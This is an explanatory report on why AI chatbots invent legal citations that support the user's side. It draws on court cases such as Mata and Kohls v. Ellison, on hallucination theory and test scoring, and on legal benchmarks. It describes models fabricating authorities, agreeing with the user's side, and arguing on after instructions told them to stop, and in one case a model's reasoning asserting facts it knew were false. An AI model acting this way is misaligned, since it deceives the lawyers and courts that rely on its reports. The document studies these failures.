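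Invented authorities that don't help the filing party occasionally reach a judge. In *Mata*, the text that ChatGPT produced for *Petersen v. Iran Air* contradicted the point for which the brief cited it, and the lawyers filed it anyway. A lawyer fooled by an invented adverse decision might also disclose it because of the duty of candour, and try to argue around it. More often, perhaps, people who believe an invented adverse decision drop the argument. They could lose a good case as a result, and the invented decision would never reach a judge.

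Uneven detection also skews the record, because opponents have more reason to look up a citation that could lose them the case than one for a rule everybody accepts. Furman mentioned the uncontroversial proposition when explaining why a reader might not have suspected the three cases, and the government's lawyers had answered the motion without noticing anything wrong. So invented cases on settled points are probably more common than the known examples suggest.

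A one-sided result can come from a slanted prompt, as it did with Steven Schwartz, as well as from selection afterwards. The even-handed chatbot in the table produces equal numbers only because its users ask neutral questions, but lawyers looking for support usually ask for authorities that favour their side.

### What evidence could tell the explanations apart

Complete chat logs, including the answers the user ignored, would help most with the real cases. A researcher could then count how many citations were invented, how many of those favoured the user, and how many the user left out of the filing. If the discarded inventions were mostly unhelpful, the user's selection would explain a lot of the one-sidedness. If the chatbot had hardly ever invented an unhelpful citation, the one-sidedness would have to come from the prompts or the model.

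A partial chat log can mislead a court about where a citation came from. In *Wadsworth*, the defendants submitted a picture of ChatGPT identifying one of the invented cases and suggested that Ayala had got his citations from ChatGPT. The court noted that ChatGPT builds on earlier messages in a conversation, and that the picture might not have shown them all. The defence lawyers' own questions may have led ChatGPT to describe the case. The court accepted that Ayala had used his firm's platform instead, and found that neither side had tried to mislead it.

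Chat logs are also limited to the questions people actually asked. To find out what other wording would have produced, a researcher has to ask the same question in different ways. For Cohen's motion, they could ask a chatbot for decisions granting early termination, for decisions refusing it, and, in a separate conversation, for decisions on how courts have handled such requests. Each version should be asked many times, since the chatbot's answers vary.

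If all versions of the question produced invented cases about equally often, asking for support would affect only which side those cases helped. More inventions in the one-sided versions than in the neutral one would mean that asking for support also made invention more frequent. The researcher could also keep the question neutral but mention which side the user represents. If the invented cases then favoured that side more often, that would point to sycophancy.

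A chatbot might invent more cases for the user's side because real ones are scarce, rather than because the user wants them. In *Mata*, real decisions went against pausing the time limit, so a chatbot asked for decisions against pausing it could have cited real ones, while one asked for decisions in favour would have had few or none to cite. A fair test would need questions on which both sides have plenty of real authority, as well as questions on which one side has none.

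### What the Charlotin database counts

Charlotin did not build his database to answer this question, though it is the natural place to look for patterns across many cases. He lists decisions that discuss a party's use of AI in more than a passing way and in which the court found or implied that the party relied on hallucinated material. With some exceptions, he leaves out cases where one side merely accuses the other. He does not try to track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court.

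An invented authority therefore gets into the database only if somebody notices it, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin learns of the decision. Some entries do not involve legal authority. In one from April 2023, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court fined a lawyer who had filed a fable he wrote with ChatGPT.

*Commit or Abstain* (Demir, 2026), an October paper on AI models that check citations, reports a total of 2,203 matters. In 933 of them (about 42%), someone cited a real authority for a claim it does not support.

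The 933 matters overlap with those involving invented cases, because one matter can involve several kinds of error. Charlotin's entry for *Mata*, for example, lists ten fabricated authorities, seven misrepresented ones and one false quotation. This overlap probably also explains why Demir's share for misrepresentation is so much higher than LawDistrict's 26%. LawDistrict counted individual errors, so a filing with ten invented cases and one misdescribed case would add ten to its count of fabrications and one to its count of misrepresentations. In Demir's count, the same filing would be one of the 933.

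The most recent breakdown by type of filer comes from Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. It downloaded Charlotin's data on 12 October 2026, when his page listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States.

| Filer in US entries | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Person without a lawyer | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyer | 587 | 39% |
| Neither (experts, judges and others) | about 20 | about 1% |

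Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings people with and without lawyers submit, so the large share of these errors that comes from people without lawyers does not show that they make them more often. But that share could matter for selection. Someone with no legal training is probably less able to recognise that a decision hurts their case, so unhelpful inventions may be more likely to remain in their filings than in a lawyer's.

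According to Vaquill, Charlotin records details of each case including the court, date, type of party, AI tool, kind of error and outcome. The list has no column for whether the false authority helped the party that cited it.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn (2025) sorted 114 US cases involving lawyers by whom the lawyer represented. The lawyer acted for the plaintiff in 64 cases and for the defendant in 35, and the other 15 fit neither label. The difference might only reflect who uses these tools, since about 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had 25 lawyers or fewer, and small firms may represent more plaintiffs. It therefore doesn't show that plaintiffs need invented support more because they have to prove their claims.

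A researcher could read the court orders behind the entries and record which side each invented authority favoured. Nearly all would presumably favour the filer, which both explanations predict, so the exceptions would be the most informative. The researcher would then want to ask the same tool the original question again, but in 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Charlotin could list the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

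## Why would a request for support produce an invented authority?

A language model without a search tool writes citations from memory, and it learns the form of a citation far more reliably than which decisions exist. A request for support also specifies what the decision should hold. The model can easily restate that holding, but it must also supply a name, a volume and a page, which are the parts it is least likely to get right.

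### How a model writes a citation from memory

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, across a huge collection of text. This stage is called pretraining. The model writes by giving every possible next token a probability, picking a likely one, adding it to the text and repeating the process, without looking anything up.

The preceding text nearly determines some parts of a citation but gives little information about others. The table shows this for the *Varghese* citation from *Mata*. The descriptions are rough because Castel's findings do not include ChatGPT's actual probabilities.

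| Part of the citation | How far the earlier text narrows it down |
|---|---|
| Varghese v. | Thousands of surnames would fit, but "v." is almost certain to follow one |
| China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd. | The request concerned airlines, so the defendant should be an airline, though many would do |
| 925 | Any volume number up to the latest is possible |
| F.3d | Few series print federal appeals decisions, so this is close to certain |
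| 1339 | Almost any number up to the length of a volume would fit |
| 11th Cir. 2019 | There are only 13 federal appeals courts, and the year has to suit the volume |

Volume numbers rise over the years, so a model can learn roughly which volumes go with which years. Patterns like this help an invented citation look right. But no pattern connects the name Varghese with page 1339, so a model can learn that kind of link only from text that contains it.

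The holding is the easiest part of an invented case to write. Steven Schwartz's prompts already stated the rule he wanted, so ChatGPT only had to put it into a judge's words. That is enough to explain why an invented case can fit an argument so closely.

Once a model has written "In Varghese v.", the natural continuation is a defendant's name, a volume number and a page number. To abstain, it would have to write something like "I know of no such case" before starting the name. Published briefs and opinions presumably contain few such sentences for a model to learn from.

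### Why rare facts lead to errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) express the contrast between regular forms and rare facts mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

They start by comparing writing with judging. Suppose a model has to sort a pile of statements, half of them valid and half false, into the right groups. Any language model can attempt this by accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that, for a pretrained model,

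rate of errors in writing ≳ 2 × rate of errors in judging

The symbol ≳ means "roughly at least", because the exact formula subtracts two corrections that are usually small. A model can judge whether a word is spelled correctly, so the formula allows it to spell well too. When it has never read about a person, it can judge whether a stated birthday is correct little better than chance. It then misjudges about half of such statements, and nearly every such birthday it writes will be wrong. The page on which an obscure decision begins poses much the same problem as the birthday.

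A further result estimates how often a pretrained model will make such errors. It covers arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern:

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, and N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of those examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data. E is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures the gap between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies, and pretraining tends to keep it small. For birthdays, E is 364, and with a billion training examples the two middle terms together subtract only about one percentage point. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

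The reasoning behind this goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 citations, and 200 of them are to decisions that appear only once. So many single appearances suggest that many other decisions are missing from the training data, and Turing's method estimates that these would account for about 20% of the citations in new legal text. A model that closely imitates legal text will produce citations of this kind about as often as lawyers do, but it can only make up the details.

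This explanation fits real citations imperfectly. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of this work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that people usually mention a publication many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other publications. Few references should therefore be singletons, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. The researchers suggest that a neural network may store references less reliably than a database of titles built from the same text. The same could be true of court decisions. Rarity probably explains errors about obscure trial rulings better than errors about leading cases.

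None of this makes an invented citation inevitable. The results apply to models straight after pretraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the research, notes that a model can abstain when it is uncertain, and later training is supposed to teach it to do so.

### Why guessing beats abstaining in tests

In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests of language models discourage abstention. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than an abstention and might score better. They examined ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty.

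The remedy they propose is a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question itself. The examiner picks a threshold t, the confidence a model should have before it answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's confidence in its answer is p, then its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. Suppose a chatbot is 20% confident in a citation and the threshold is 75%. The penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, so the expected score for giving the citation is 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2. Abstaining scores 0 and is clearly better. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty at this threshold as 2, a slip that the 2026 version does not repeat.)

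| Confidence in the citation | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a 3-point penalty | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

A lawyer would presumably want a high threshold, since a false citation can bring a court penalty, while an unnecessary abstention only means another search. It is unclear how high the threshold should be. Demir weighted a wrong citation 1, 5 or 10 times as heavily as an unnecessary review, but called these weights illustrative because he knew of no empirical estimate for legal research.

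An experiment in the 2026 paper shows how the marking scheme can work against a safer model. The researchers gave four leading models of 2025 a set of 4,326 factual questions. As a simple safeguard, they then had each model answer every question twice and abstain if it found that its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also removed some correct answers. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so the safer version would look worse on an ordinary leaderboard. With a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

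This is good evidence that common tests reward guessing, but less direct evidence that they caused the guessing in any particular chatbot. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, designs and finished models with these scores in mind. That is plausible, but they did not train one model under each marking scheme and compare them. Developers can also resist the incentive. On the same set of questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors than its older o4-mini, even though o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

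Telling a model about the penalty helps, but not enough. The four models abstained more often when the question set a higher threshold. Even so, without the safeguard, all four had negative average scores when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by refusing to answer anything.

### Three causes and what each predicts

The scoring argument does not explain why an invented case would help one side, because a model that has learned to guess will guess on any subject. Three more specific causes could contribute when a lawyer asks for support: a gap in the model's knowledge, a prompt worded as if support exists, and training that rewards pleasing answers. These causes can operate together, but each would produce different results.

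A language model can invent an answer when it lacks the relevant knowledge, even if the prompt doesn't favor any particular answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. If gaps like this explain invented cases, neutral legal questions should produce them too, including some that don't help the user. Obscure areas of law should produce more of them than familiar ones.

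The second possible cause is the wording of the request. For example, "Give me some cases" implies that some exist. If that implication matters, adding "or tell me if there are none" should reduce the number of invented cases. A request for decisions *against* the lawyer's client should also produce invented ones.

Some related evidence suggests that models too readily accept what users give them. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) built 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws affect one another. In one test, they altered the legal documents that accompanied the questions, such as by changing a date or the scope of a rule. The instructions allowed models to disregard material that looked misleading, but models still tended to trust it, especially larger models. The researchers call this "citation sycophancy", although it concerns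 deference to a document, not to the user's side. A mistaken assumption in a prompt differs somewhat from a doctored document, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

The remaining cause is preference training. After pretraining, developers commonly show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. Molfetta and colleagues, citing earlier work by Perez, Sharma and others, write that this method has inadvertently encouraged models to put agreement with the user ahead of the truth. In legal research, a person comparing two answers may prefer a helpful case to an admission that the model found none, especially if they don't look up the case.

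If this is the cause, a model's account of the law should change with the side the user appears to be on, even when the question stays the same. Neither a knowledge gap nor the wording of the request would explain that change.

| Change to the prompt | Prediction from a knowledge gap | Prediction from an assumption in the prompt | Prediction from training to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about familiar law instead of obscure law | Fewer inventions | Little change | Little change |
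| Add "or tell me if there are none" | Little change | Fewer inventions | Perhaps fewer, since the user now seems willing to hear it |
| Keep a neutral question but reveal the user's side | No change | No change | The law reported shifts towards that side |

A shift towards the user's side would be strong evidence of sycophancy, but weaker evidence of its source. Pretraining could also produce some of it. Legal writers who begin by stating that they represent the tenant usually go on to describe the law in the tenant's favour, and a model that imitates them might do the same. A researcher could check this by comparing the same model before and after preference training.

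Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related problem in *DLawBench*. For 461 real disputes from China and the United States, legal experts separated what one party believed from what the court found. A simulated client then described the dispute as that party saw it, and the model being tested could ask questions for up to ten turns before writing a legal memo. One of the failures they found was "legal sycophancy", their term for when a model turns the client's unverified story into analysis that favours the client.

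GPT-5.5, the best of the 26 models, scored 0.934 out of 1 for keeping its claims within what the consultation supported, but only 0.541 for addressing the legal points that the experts considered necessary. A model can avoid making up facts and still give a client poor legal analysis. These scores cover the facts and how the client framed them, not invented authorities, so they do not show whether a model would invent a case to support the user's side.

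### Support that is hard to recall, missing or contrary

How much each cause matters depends on the actual law, which the lawyer may not know when asking. For example, the lawyer for the tenant who sued two days late because she was in hospital might ask a chatbot for decisions that excused a late claim because of illness.

Suppose first that such a decision exists but the chatbot cannot recall it. Its training data may have included many statements that courts sometimes excuse late claims, but the chatbot may not have retained the name or number of any decision that did. That gap is enough to explain why it invents one, and the invented case may even state the law correctly. Michael Cohen's motion was probably an example, because judges had granted early release from supervision many times. The best answer would be that such decisions probably exist and that the lawyer should search a legal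 database for them.

Suppose no court has ever excused a late claim on the grounds of illness. The chatbot then has no real case to recall, so better memory would not help. The request's assumption that such a case exists matters more here, because an accurate answer has to contradict it.

A chatbot working from memory cannot easily tell these two situations apart. In both, no particular case comes to hand. Its confidence in a citation should therefore combine two probabilities:

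confidence in the citation = chance that a supporting case exists × chance of recalling it correctly if it does

If the chatbot gives a 50% chance that some court has excused a late claim for illness, and a 40% chance that it would recall the decision correctly if so, its confidence in the citation should be 20%. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, guessing has an expected score of −2.2. If no such decision exists, the guess is certain to lose 3 points, whereas on an ordinary test it would lose nothing.

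The law may also be against the tenant. If her state's highest court has ruled that illness never excuses a late claim, the chatbot should report that ruling, which the lawyer most needs to know about, and not just say that it found no support. The chatbot may omit the ruling because it never learned of it, or because the lawyer asked only for helpful decisions. Training to please is the better explanation if the chatbot knows about the ruling and changes its account of the law to suit the user.

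*Mata* belongs in this last group, because *Ireland* had rejected Schwartz's argument. If a model without a search tool described *Ireland* correctly to the airline's lawyer but told the passenger's lawyer that bankruptcy extends the time limit, a lack of knowledge could not explain the error. A current model might do well only because *Mata* made *Ireland* much better known, so a researcher would also need to test less famous disputes.

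### The placeholder in *Kohls v. Ellison*

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal case in Minnesota, an AI tool seems to have supplied references that no one meant to request. Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson were challenging a state law against using deepfakes (realistic AI-generated fakes) to injure a candidate or influence an election. Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, defended the law with a sworn declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies communication and technology. The declaration cited two academic articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third, according to the district court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion*.

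Hancock had used GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT, to help with his draft. According to the law firm Dechert (2024), he explained that he wrote bullet points and asked the tool to turn them into paragraphs. He had left "[cite]" where a reference belonged, as a reminder to himself. GPT-4o replaced the reminders with invented sources, which he missed when he reviewed the text. "I did not mean for GPT-4o to insert a citation," he wrote, as quoted in Route Fifty's *Misinformation expert used AI to draft testimony containing misinformation about AI* (2024).

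If this is what happened, the placeholder worked like a very strong version of "give me some cases". It came with a claim Hancock had already made, at a point where the obvious thing to write was a source for it. Hancock did not have to ask for persuasive evidence, or for evidence on Ellison's side, because his bullet points already specified what each source needed to support.

The explanation rests on Hancock's own account, and he had good reason to present the mistake as an innocent one. He also admitted he could not remember exactly what he had typed. In *Plaintiffs’ Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison’s Motion* (2024), a brief for the challengers, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute argued that he did not need to rely on memory, because ChatGPT keeps logs of past conversations. The institute wanted the judge to exclude the declaration, but its point was fair, and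 the logs would be much better evidence of how the model came to invent the articles. Judge Laura Provinzino called Hancock's explanation plausible, though her order does not mention the placeholder.

It is also unclear how much real support was available. Fox News quotes an earlier memo in which the challengers' lawyers accepted that Hancock "could have cited a real study" similar to one of his claims. Another claim, that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos than false text, proved harder to support. Hancock offered an editorial he had written as a replacement source, but the institute replied that, according to the editorial, people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video. The editorial did suggest that deepfakes might have a greater *impact* than verbal deception, which is a different and more tentative claim.

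On 10 January 2025, Provinzino excluded the whole declaration. Hancock stood by his claims, and she did not think he had cited fake sources on purpose, but she held that the false citations had destroyed his credibility with the court. She was particularly troubled that he normally used software to check references in his academic articles but had not done so for a statement made under penalty of perjury.

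### Is a model that invents support only obeying?

One objection is that the fault lies with the request, because a model told to argue for one side is only following instructions. Schwartz asked for cases showing that bankruptcy pauses the time limit, and ChatGPT supplied them.

But Schwartz asked for one-sided support, not made-up cases. A citation is useful in a brief only if the judge can look it up, so a request for case law means real decisions unless the user indicates otherwise. Suppose a senior lawyer tells a junior colleague to find cases for the tenant. A colleague who searches and reports that there are none has followed the instruction as well as anyone could, while one who makes up a case has not followed it at all, however well the case suits the tenant.

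The objection is stronger when the prompt is ambiguous about whether the authority should exist. A law teacher might ask for a practice problem with imaginary precedents, and Kalai and colleagues accept that a model may state falsehoods when asked for fiction. Hancock's placeholder was ambiguous in a different way. GPT-4o could reasonably have taken it as an instruction to add a reference, but such an instruction would still call for a real one.

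Obedience also doesn't explain why models answer when their instructions tell them to abstain. DeepSeek-V3 gave wrong birthdays after Kalai and colleagues told it to answer only if it knew. Demir cites a legal study in which most models kept producing arguments despite instructions to stop if there was no factual basis. Neither example involves invented cases.

The objection is right that users can ask better questions. A lawyer who writes "tell me if you know of no such case" at least gives the model a way to follow the instruction without inventing a case. But the birthday example suggests this will not always be enough.

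## What happens in experiments when the authority asked for does not exist?

Language models often supply an authority when no suitable one is available, even when they are not asked to argue for one side. How often they do so varies greatly between models given identical prompts, so the request for support can't be the whole explanation. None of these experiments compares neutral and one-sided wordings of the same legal question, which would be the best test of whether asking for support makes models invent authorities more often.

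### Invented cases in drafted documents

Liu and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT invents cases when it drafts legal documents. They gave the same 92 prompts to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 (late 2025). Each had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so litigants without lawyers probably used these models. The prompts asked for documents similar to those in which courts had found invented citations. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions.

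GPT-3.5 invented about 25% of its citations, while the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, invented 1.23%. The rate rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, an increase unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

A rate of 1% or 6% may sound tolerable, but a brief usually cites many cases. If a model invents a share r of its citations, and each error is independent of the others, then in a brief with n citations

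chance of at least one invention = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

| Model | Invented citations | Chance of at least one in 10 citations | In 20 citations | In 40 citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Best GPT-4o release | 1.23% | 12% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 49% | 74% | 93% |

The errors are probably not independent. A model that lacks information about one area of law may produce several fake cases in the same brief, as MX2.law seems to have done in *Wadsworth*, where eight of the nine cases were fake. Suppose GPT-5.1 wrote briefs of 20 citations, and every brief with any fake citations had eight. An overall rate of 6.57% would then put fake citations in about 16% of briefs, compared with 74% if the errors were independent. The true figure for briefs of this length is probably between the two.

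Newer models also cite more cases per document, which raises the chance that a brief contains an invented case even if the rate per citation stays the same. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, with a median of over 500 later citations each, while the median for one GPT-4o model was 105. The GPT-4o models invented far fewer cases than GPT-3.5 even though they relied on less famous ones, so rarity can't be the only factor, and something else about the models must have improved.

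All eight models received the same prompts, but the rate of invented cases fell by a factor of about 20 and then rose again, so a drafting request alone doesn't determine how often a model will invent cases. The experiment can't show how much the request contributed, because Liu and colleagues did not compare these prompts with neutral questions on the same points. They also did not report separate results for arguments that had no real support. Their rates exclude real cases cited for the wrong point, so the share of citations that would mislead a judge was probably higher.

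### Wrong authorities in answers to plain questions

Models also give wrong citations when the user wants to know what the law is. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 1,042 questions to answer without internet access. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and legal experts reviewed them. Some were multiple-choice, and others asked for a short written answer or the solution to a legal problem.

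The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered about 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Written answers were much worse, and no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. Only about half of the legal norms the models cited, such as articles of a code, were correct. The rest were the wrong norms or did not exist.

Most of these questions did not ask the model to help one party, so a model can cite false law even when no one asks it for one-sided support. The finding groups invented citations with real norms that did not apply, so it does not show how many were invented. An AI judge assessed the citations, though the researchers checked it against human experts.

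A Japanese study supports the idea that models invent more where their knowledge is thinner. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent that models mentioned in their answers to the exam's writing task. The annotator marked 66.9% of references to precedents as hallucinations, compared with 14.8% of references to laws. These figures include real authorities whose contents the model misquoted. Legal codes are shorter than the body of case law, and legal writers often quote articles from the codes, so a model has more chances to learn them.

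Criminal procedure had the fewest references and the highest error rate, 41.4%. Weak knowledge of the subject seems to have led the models to cite somewhat fewer authorities, but not few enough to avoid the errors.

In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) made requests much closer to "give me some cases". They turned 1,000 recent US court opinions into research questions that a lawyer might ask, and tested whether 21 models without a search tool could name the authorities the courts had cited. In one version of the task the models had to produce the whole list, and in another they saw part of it and had to supply the rest.

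The researchers scored each answer by combining precision, the share of the model's citations that were on the court's list, with recall, the share of the court's list that the model found:

score = 100 × 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a court cited ten authorities. A model that lists 20 cases and gets one of the ten right has a precision of 5% and a recall of 10%, and scores 6.7. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 6.80 when producing the whole list and 6.35 when completing a partial one.

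A model could also earn a low score by admitting that it did not know. Chen and colleagues therefore took the answers that scored 40 or less and worked out how many of them named a specific authority:

misleading answer rate = low-scoring answers that name an authority / all low-scoring answers

The calculation also included a task in which models had to identify a real case from an anonymous description of its facts. The rate was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models and 89% for GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini was also worse than OpenAI's older o4-mini at finding the court's authorities. This resembles GPT-5-mini's results on Kalai and colleagues' factual questions.

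These figures do not measure how often models invented citations. Judges do not cite every relevant case, so the test would count an answer as misleading if it named a real, helpful decision that the court had left out. The instructions also told models to act as legal research experts and list the relevant citations directly, which did little to encourage them to abstain.

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues told the models that they could express uncertainty. The models then abstained more often and made fewer confident fabrications, but the citations they did give were no more accurate. This is some evidence that the wording of a request matters. Adding "or tell me if you don't know of any" may reduce the number of fake cases a lawyer receives, but is unlikely to produce more real ones.

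Earlier models hardly ever abstained from answering when researchers asked about particular cases. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), by Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 with questions that included whether a given case was real. Without worked examples in the prompt, all four had an abstention rate of zero on that question, at every level of the federal courts. Many did abstain when asked for a quotation, so they were able to. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), the hallucination rates in the 2024 research ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. These rates are a poor guide to how often a current chatbot would invent a citation, because the models are now old and the rates cover many kinds of question about court cases.

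### Removing the right answer

These studies mostly asked for authorities that exist. Demir tested what happens when the right one is missing. He used CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions made from real US court opinions. Each question shows a passage in which a judge cites an earlier case, but hides the judge's short description of what the earlier court decided (the holding). The model has to choose the hidden description from five similar options.

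Demir added a sixth option stating that none of the other five was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so that the sixth option became the correct answer. In one passage, for example, a judge cites *In re Bernal* while declining to create a remedy that would have been fairer to the appellant in hindsight. The substitute holding concerned remedies that a party had not sought in time. All six generative models, which answer by writing text, chose the substitute.

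He compared them with four "decision models". These are a newer type of AI model, first released in September 2026, that gives a probability for each option instead of writing an answer.

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
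| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |

When none of the five holdings offered was correct, GPT-4o-mini picked one anyway slightly more often than the 83% expected from choosing at random among the five holdings and the option to abstain. It still distinguished these questions from the others to some extent, abstaining on 14.4% of them and on only 2.1% of the questions that had a correct holding.

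Both columns matter, because a model could avoid every wrong pick by always abstaining. Jev picked a wrong holding least often, but it declined to answer about a quarter of the questions it could have answered. From Demir's figures, about 16% of the holdings Jev picked were on questions with no correct holding, compared with 15% for Gemini, even though Gemini answered many more questions, and 29% for GPT-4o-mini.

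The model's stated confidence could help identify many of the wrong picks, but only with a strict cut-off. In one trial, GPT-6 Luna answered 1,000 questions and gave its confidence in each answer. When no holding was right, it still picked one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. Treating every answer below 90% confidence as an abstention cut the wrong picks considerably, but Demir notes that finding such a threshold requires questions with known answers.

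Training can change this behaviour. Before extra training, Qwen3-8B, a small model, abstained on most questions, including 58% of those with a correct holding. After training on 10,000 questions with the correct answers marked, it picked wrongly 38.1% of the time and abstained unnecessarily 7.2% of the time. That is close to Gemini's performance, although the training questions were the same kind as the test questions.

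This evidence bears only indirectly on fabricated citations. Every option was a real holding, so the models could not invent one, and a wrong pick is closer to citing a real case for something it does not hold. The question asked which holding the judge had given, not which one would help a client, so the high rates of wrong picks suggest that models tend to supply an answer when the right one is missing, even when no party benefits.

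Most of the generative models were small and inexpensive, and those with a reasoning setting ran at the lowest level above "none". Larger models or more reasoning might give better results, but Demir cautions against assuming so, citing AbstentionBench, an earlier test in which training models to reason sometimes made them worse at abstaining.

Reward models may be part of the problem. A reward model scores possible answers, and developers train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (September 2026), Franzone, Noël and colleagues tested whether an honest abstention scores higher than an unsupported answer. They took 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and, in half the versions, removed the passage that contained the answer and left ten others. When one model answered anyway and another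 admitted that the material was insufficient, a good reward model should have given the admission the higher score.

The researchers first tried 14 general-purpose models and some specialist reward models on a similar non-legal test. Most did only slightly better than chance at choosing the better-supported answer. Further training on pairs of good and bad answers helped, especially with recognising when to abstain. On the legal questions, the best training method raised accuracy by up to 25.6 percentage points.

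If a company trained a chatbot with a reward model that could not recognise a justified abstention, the training would do little to teach the chatbot to abstain. But Franzone and colleagues tested openly available models, not the reward models behind ChatGPT or its competitors. Their results show only that such training is a possible cause of the fake cases in court filings.

### Arguing a case without a basis

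In the closest test of advocacy mode, *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to argue trade secret disputes using two earlier cases as precedents. Each case was a short list of facts from a standard set of 26, such as "the owner took security measures" or "the owner disclosed the information in public". A program made up the combinations, so the models did not have to remember any real law.

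The model first wrote the plaintiff's argument, citing a precedent that shared helpful facts with the current dispute. It then wrote the defendant's response, which explained how that precedent differed from the dispute and cited the other precedent. Finally, it wrote the plaintiff's reply.

In 30 of the 90 sets, neither precedent shared any facts with the current dispute. For example, the owner in the current dispute had taken security measures, and the rival had used invasive methods to get the information. In one precedent, the owner had disclosed the information in negotiations and in a public forum. In the other, outsiders could work out the information from the product or obtain it elsewhere. The prompt told models to give a fixed reply and stop if they found no shared facts.

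GPT-4o stopped in 26 of the 30 sets, Qwen-QWQ-32B in 17, Llama-4-Maverick in 15, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B in seven and Llama-3-70B in one. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-4-Scout and Llama-3-8B never stopped. These rates are rough because there were only 30 sets. GPT-4o's true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 95%, but the gap between it and the models that never stopped is far too wide to be due to chance.

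When the precedents did share facts with the dispute, the same models rarely made up facts. All eight scored above 90% for matching facts to the right case. In the hopeless sets, most still scored fairly high on this measure, and GPT-4o reached 99%. The models mostly described the individual cases correctly but wrongly treated them as support for an argument. The result is therefore more relevant to misdescribed authorities than to invented ones.

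One failure is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the instructions. DeepSeek's written reasoning included the requirement to look for shared facts first and stop if there were none. It then falsely stated that the current dispute and the precedent both involved security measures and a rival who knew the information was confidential.

The experiment shows that models can write an argument when asked for one, even when the prompt explicitly gives them the option not to. It doesn't show that the models wanted to please a particular side, because each had to argue for both. The experiment also didn't include a neutral question, such as "Do these cases share any facts?" Some models might have answered that wrongly too, which would point to poor comparison of the cases. A model that answered "no" and then wrote the argument anyway would show the effect of being asked for one.

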